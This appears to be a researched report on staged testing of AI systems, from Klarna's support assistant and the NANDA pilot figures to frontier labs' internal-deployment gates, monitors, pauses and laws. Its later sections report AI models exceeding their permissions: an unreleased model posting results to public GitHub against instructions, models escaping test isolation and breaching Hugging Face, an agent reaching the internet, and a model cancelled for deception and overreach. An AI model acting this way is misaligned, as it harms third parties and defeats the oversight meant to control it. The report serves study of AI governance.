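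An average satisfaction score can also hide a problem with difficult requests. Suppose nine chats in ten are simple. If satisfaction with those rises from 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5 and satisfaction with the rest falls from 4.3 to 3.4, the average stays at 4.3. The comparison with human agents would also be misleading if they were handling the harder third of the chats. None of the February figures separates simple requests from complex ones.

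Klarna stopped hiring while it was still learning how well its AI assistant worked. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that the freeze lasted more than a year as the company concentrated on AI. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He promised to invest in human support, and PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him as saying that customers should always be able to reach a person.

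Klarna's return to human agents was limited, though many people took the chief executive's remark as an admission that the assistant had failed. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first" and would still not replace employees who left, except by hiring freelance customer-service agents. The remark also doesn't show how much of the lower quality came from AI. Klarna had outsourced more of its operations too, and judging outsourced human service mainly by cost can lower its quality as well.

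Klarna presents the change as an adjustment to how it divides the work. In *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) reports that the chief executive clarified that AI handles simple tasks and skilled people handle complex ones. CX Dive reports that Klarna found no drop in customer satisfaction after introducing the assistant, and later repeated that it was on a par with human agents. By November 2025, Klarna credited the assistant with the work of 853 agents and savings of $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

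The analyst Kate Leggett was much more critical, telling CX Dive that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". She said customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Both accounts may be right, since a system can satisfy most customers and repeatedly fail the few whose problems are unusual. The public figures don't show how many people were in that second group or how the failures affected them.

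In February 2026 the chief executive again admitted that Klarna had "focused too much on cost", according to CX Foundation (2026). He described a two-tier service, with AI for basic questions and people for a "VIP" experience. CX Dive reports that Klarna was recruiting some of its customers as agents who could choose their hours. It also reports that the company still planned to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long term. So Klarna had kept its aim of saving labour, but had learned that some customers valued a person more than a quick answer.

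Klarna might have learned some of this earlier by taking a few thousand old chats, picking out the complicated ones, and asking experienced agents to grade the assistant's replies to them. A bad result probably wouldn't have stopped the launch, because the assistant seems to have worked well on simple requests. But it could have led Klarna to send customers with complicated requests to a person sooner and to keep hiring people for that work.

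Klarna began more cautiously with its next assistant. Its announcement, *From returns to restaurant bookings* (November 2026), describes an assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage and can buy products for users. A wrong purchase could harm a customer more than a vague answer. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that only a small group had access at first, which limited how many customers were exposed to mistakes while the company learned how people used it.

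### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure about company pilots comes from the NANDA report, which Estrada (2025) covered in *MIT report* under the headline that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The data that Challapally and colleagues present don't support such a high failure rate. If the rate were that high, the usual sequence would be stopping nearly every pilot, and few unstable systems would be in wide use.

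| Type of tool | Organisations that investigated it | Organisations that piloted it | Organisations that implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% consists of the organisations that had not successfully implemented a task-specific tool, most of which had never piloted one. Of all the organisations that did pilot one, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate was 75%, compared with 20% for general-purpose chatbots. The mistake appears in the report's own summary as well as the headline, since the summary says that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return".

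Challapally and colleagues counted a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, but nobody audited the returns. A tool that saved a company a modest amount of time could therefore count as a failure, and a mediocre tool could count as a success if an enthusiastic manager overstated its effect.

The sample was small and not random. Besides conducting interviews at 52 organisations, the researchers surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They say the percentages come from individual interviews and are "directionally accurate", and that sample sizes varied by category. If the calculation included all 52 organisations, 5% would be two or three of them.

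The research ran from January to June 2025, but large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full implementation, so some of the pilots counted as failures may have been unfinished. The models have improved greatly since then. NANDA also had an interest in the result, because the report recommends agents that remember and learn from feedback, and names NANDA's own framework as part of the infrastructure for them.

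The interviews still help explain why tools disappoint people. When asked what got in the way of wider use, people most often cited unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about output quality. Some users complained that tools broke down in unusual cases. A value test can catch some unstable systems because people stop using a tool that keeps failing. It is much less likely to catch a system that is usually excellent but occasionally makes errors that nobody notices.

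Stopping the official pilot doesn't always end the exposure either. Only about 40% of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but employees at more than 90% of them regularly used personal AI tools for work. In effect, these tools had gone into wider use without any checks first.

### What public bodies ask for first

Guidance for public bodies tends to require more evidence before a system affects anyone. Guidance for British police forces, Australian agencies and England's health service calls for formal tests, sign-off or a safety assessment before full use. A measured saving wouldn't satisfy any of these requirements.

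One reason for the difference is that people can't easily avoid a public body. A shopper who dislikes Klarna's assistant can pay another way, but someone wrongly flagged by a police tool can't switch to another police force. A public body also needs a legal basis for its decisions, and an average saving across thousands of cases won't help if it has to defend one of them in court. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. It could still have looked successful in a pilot that measured only how quickly it answered.

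Guidance is only useful if somebody enforces it, as Ontario's purchase of AI scribes showed. Strict rules can also delay a tool that would have helped people. But companies could adopt part of the public approach at little cost. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before moving from a pilot to full use, with stricter levels for agents that act without a person checking. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

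### The case for small pilots

A company does not need to finish every stability test before anyone tries a tool. A small, reversible pilot is a cheap way to identify useless tools, and the cost argument for testing value first applies well to companies with many tools to choose from. If the NANDA figures are roughly right, a company that pilots 20 task-specific tools will keep about five. Running full stability tests on all 20 first would include about 15 that nobody was going to use. A low success rate in pilots can therefore mean that they are screening out useless tools as intended.

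Challapally and colleagues describe a lawyer whose firm spent $50,000 on a specialised contract tool, but who kept using ChatGPT for drafting because it gave her better results. A month's trial with a few lawyers might well have saved the firm that money by revealing the problem before it bought the tool. The firm could not have learned that its lawyers didn't want the tool's summaries by testing whether the tool gave the same summary every time.

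The defence depends on the pilot staying small and easy to undo. One head of IT at a financial company told the researchers that after a team has trained a system on its workflows, "the switching costs become prohibitive". A company that redesigns its processes around a tool during the pilot, or stops hiring because of the first results, has already made a commitment that the pilot was supposed to help it decide on.

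A pilot can also supply requests for the stability test. The insurer could save 200 real requests from its handlers, add some awkward and dishonest ones, and run each eight times on the version it intends to buy, using dummy accounts and the permissions it intends to grant. A request that fails one time in ten would then have a 57% chance of failing at least once, compared with 10% in a single try. Experienced handlers would have to check at least 1,600 answers, which might take one person several weeks, but the insurer would find out how stable the assistant is before two thousand staff depended on it.

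## Use of frontier AI models inside laboratories before release

Laboratories that sell AI models usually use them for their own work before customers can. This is called internal deployment, and it also covers models that a developer's staff and systems use but that are never released. The first users are mostly programmers and researchers, who can get a lot of value from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) while their colleagues are still testing whether it is safe to sell. An approval step at public release therefore comes late, because by then the model may have been doing real work for weeks or months.

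### What happens before release

Suppose a laboratory gives a new model to 1,000 engineers, who each give it ten coding tasks a day. If the release tests take 60 working days, the model works on 600,000 tasks before anyone decides whether to sell it. A serious fault that occurs once in 50,000 tasks would happen about 12 times in that period.

The number of employees also understates the exposure, because the model may act on systems that affect many other people, and a mistake there could harm someone who has never used it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on OpenAI's safety rules, reports that a model in staff use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Some effects also outlast the model. If it writes part of the software that trains or monitors its successor, that software stays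 in place even if the lab decides not to release the model.

In an early example, OpenAI announced in about May 2026 that an unreleased model, built to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. The model's value was therefore public before the company knew how it would behave in everyday use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited number of staff used the model under monitoring, it took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not revealed. In one case it published a result in a public GitHub repository, although it had been told to post results only on Slack. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work. That did no obvious harm, but a leaked password or customer record would have been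 just as hard to take back.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Staff then got limited access again.

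OpenAI concluded, as it had after the GPT-4o update, that developers also need to learn from real use. This is reasonable, since few people had experience with models that work for days at a time. But OpenAI knew it had built this model for long tasks, and its existing tests were designed for models that work on shorter ones. It could probably have found some of the failures with longer trials on dummy accounts.

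### The 2025 framework

OpenAI's rules at the time mostly applied to deployment. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covered risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It set two capability thresholds in each of three areas. A model reached High if it significantly increased an existing danger, and Critical if it created a new kind of danger. The table shows the safeguards OpenAI listed for a model at the High threshold.

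| Area | During development | Before large-scale staff use | Before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Security controls | None listed | Safeguards against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against a model that acts against its developers' intentions | Safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | None listed | None listed |

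OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, whether or not it planned to release the model. Below that threshold, most of the extra protection depended on whether OpenAI released the model, with cybersecurity the main exception.

The gap matters most for self-improvement, because a laboratory speeds up AI research by using a model internally, not by selling it. OpenAI defined High capability in this area as having the same effect, relative to 2024, as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A manager could describe a successful value test in almost the same words. One sign of the Critical level was progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, which nobody could observe until staff had used the model for that long. OpenAI also listed an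 earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, so it did not have to wait for months of faster progress.

The final decision was OpenAI's. A group of the company's leaders recommended safeguards, senior management could reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversaw the decision.

Other developers had similar or weaker rules. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI reported having no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said its requirements for internal deployment were less strict than those for release. OpenAI replied that Critical models would need additional safeguards during development. It had no such models yet and expected to update its framework before it had one.

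### From July to September 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, a day after an internal service failed.

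日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so it would never have gone through a release gate. The harm also occurred during a safety test, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Running such a test earlier warns a laboratory sooner of a dangerous ability, but it also risks harm unless the laboratory has first tested the test environment's isolation.

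In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest model intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

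OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. OpenAI had expected to update its rules before this happened, but it began only weeks beforehand. It was therefore setting the standard that a model it already had would need to meet, which invites leniency, although it also knew more about the danger than it had in 2025. Specifying provisional safeguards that year would have reduced the temptation to be lenient.

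The next pause came three weeks later. On 20 September, an AI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot, although it should not have had access to the wider internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

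After this incident, response speed became a safety concern. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This helps only if someone gives the order promptly, and in September most of the delay came after a person had started investigating. OpenAI has also made work stop automatically in one case, when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

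### Safety cases and the November rules

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI proposed a new kind of evidence in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Developers of other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power stations, already use safety cases.

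A laboratory might claim that a training run won't harm anyone outside the building because the model has no route to the internet, a monitor would notice an escape, and staff could stop the run before it did damage. Each part of this argument needs its own evidence. The laboratory could report how many attempts to break the isolation failed, how many planted incidents the monitor caught, and how long staff took to stop a run in a drill. On 20 September, OpenAI's systems would have done well on detection but badly on stopping a run.

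A safety case requires both a good test score and an explanation of why that score means the risk is acceptable. Even a well-organised argument can depend on a false assumption, as when Boeing assumed in its assessment of MCAS that pilots would respond quickly. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities appear as models improve. It calls them an "aspirational north star", so for now they are a goal rather than a fixed condition for training.

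OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. The table combines these rules with the September guidelines.

| Gate | What changes after it | Evidence that OpenAI asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Before frontier training continues | The model keeps learning in an isolated environment | Safety documents, and tests in which OpenAI's strongest models try to break the isolation |
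| From research to staff use | The model can reach the internet, source code and internal systems | Tests of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and of how easily people can monitor it |
| From staff use to release | Many more people use the model, including some who want to do harm | Wider safety and alignment tests, simulated attacks for the most advanced models, outside tests for the most capable ones, and a review of alerts from staff use |

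Only the alignment check has clearly moved earlier. In 2025, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale staff use only for models that had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. Now its frontier models have to pass alignment tests before staff can use them outside the isolated research environment. Some of these tests use deployment simulation. OpenAI also applies the same filters against cyber and biological misuse to staff as to the public.

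During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Its models haven't finished their safety training at that point, and researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than any customer would. For example, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents together on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which was too many for people to check every action individually.

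Outside testing hasn't moved as early in the process. OpenAI lists third-party tests as a check before release, so its staff may use a model for months before anyone independent examines it. The company still writes the tests, judges the results and decides whether to proceed. Its rules allow it to stop training or cancel a release when the evidence falls short, but the earlier gates will be binding in practice only if it stops a useful model that fails one.

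### GPT-6.1 Astra at the release gate

The best evidence from OpenAI that a late validation stage can stop a release is its decision in September to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, due the following month, because of deception and overreach. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model, so this was a real test of that stage. The GPT-4o update had passed a much weaker check the year before.

However, a gate could face harder tests than this cancellation. OpenAI still had the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation only delayed an improvement by a month or two. Boeing would have lost much more by cancelling the 737 MAX in 2016. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and another public failure could have been very expensive. A gate that works under those conditions might not work for a model that is a year ahead of its competitors,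 or for one whose faults are less obvious.

Even a binding release gate controls only release. If staff had already used GPT-6.1 Astra for coding and research, cancelling it did not undo that exposure. Under the November rules, a similar model must undergo an alignment test before staff outside the research environment can use it. Such a test might have caught the problem sooner and at lower cost, though some faults could still have appeared only in longer or more varied work.

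### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its own measures on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, sets out principles for new laws and the voluntary steps the company was taking. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists the main steps. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and related work.

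This check comes earlier than any in OpenAI's 2025 framework because the next model doesn't exist yet. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. That condition makes the delay more like a gate than a pause of fixed length, although Anthropic itself decides what counts as satisfactory.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited the full internal deployment of one model until the company had done more tests. The internal limit matters because a pause in release alone could lengthen the period in which only the laboratory benefits from a model. Staff would keep using it to build the next one.

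The training delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six-week delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time, "but far from all" of it. The two views may be compatible if the next model arrives several weeks late but the research that leads to more dangerous models hardly slows.

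*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause could be worthwhile even if the forecasters are right, because better security would protect the next model whenever it arrived. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably need an international agreement.

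Under the other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The measure limits one kind of internal use and is a rare example of a company delaying the benefit it gets from its own product. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period works as a check only if somebody has to review a test result before it ends. Otherwise, a laboratory that found nothing in 14 days because it ran few tests could still proceed. The length of the period also limits what testers can learn. They can look for rare faults by running thousands of copies of a model at once, but they can't observe the end of a three-week task in two weeks. OpenAI's experience suggests that faults in long tasks are among those that ordinary tests miss.

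Häggström criticizes the offer more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calling it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach an extreme level of capability once it is improving itself, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, test the same idea in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on speculative assumptions about future progress. They measure how far the rule slows development, and a short wait could still be useful if testers found a serious fault during it.

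### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers' internal use of their models. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from this use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state, normally every three months, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it.

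SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass any particular test before staff or the public use it. It mainly holds developers to their own promises. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its published framework, which makes any test it has voluntarily required somewhat more binding. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

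New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's approach, so it will probably cover internal use in a similar way, through frameworks and reports.

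The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to fully assess the most serious risks before they put a model on the European market, and to make lighter checks during development. They normally give regulators a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. The code therefore covers some work inside the laboratory, but the legal duties depend mainly on a model being on the market. A research model that never leaves the company, like the main one in the July incident, may fall largely outside them.

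OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet the Californian and European rules. When it announced the document in May 2026, OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework included internal practices that went beyond what the law required, so much of the protection inside the laboratory was voluntary.

The US federal government also has a voluntary framework, which a June 2026 executive order called for, that lets developers give it access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Because this access is timed to release, staff may have been using a model long before the government sees it. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the government has acted more forcefully. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used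 export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Officials can therefore stop a release without a formal approval requirement, but developers can't easily know in advance what evidence would satisfy them.

Amodei's proposals would extend the law to more of what happens inside laboratories. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposals, which include having outside evaluators work inside a company with the same kind of access as employees. Independent testing could then begin in the period when staff first use a model, which is the largest gap left by OpenAI's November rules.

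### The cost to safety research

One objection to early gates is that safety researchers need powerful models too. They use them to attack and monitor other models, and to study faults that weaker models don't have. If nobody can use a new model until the tests are finished, the people who write the tests may have less to work with. For example, OpenAI's September pause halted evaluation of the company's most capable models for 11 days, as well as training. The 20% overhead for monitoring also uses computing power that could have gone into safety experiments.

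The laboratories' main answer is to allow some uses earlier than others. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only research to improve capabilities, so its safety researchers can start work on a new model immediately. OpenAI lets researchers study models in isolation before other staff use them. It also argues for limited, monitored use because staff found faults in its long-running model that the tests had missed. OpenAI's argument is good against a gate that forbids all use, but much weaker against a gate that requires a small group, a tested monitor and a way to stop the model quickly.

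The two kinds of research are also hard to separate. When OpenAI worked on the long-running model's faults, it found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the model to remember them kept it better aligned, but a model that remembers instructions better is also more useful and could speed up the next round of research. Under a rule like Anthropic's, someone would have to decide whether that work could start on the first day or had to wait two weeks, and a company in a close race has an incentive to call it safety research.

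Competition is the other reason laboratories give for not setting stricter gates alone. OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's suggestion that developers agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. OpenAI wants the first check to examine how well people can monitor a model. If rivals had to meet the same standard, a laboratory might be able to spend longer on safety research without falling behind. But OpenAI hasn't yet proposed an exact threshold or said how a developer would pass, and those details would determine whether the gate could stop anyone.
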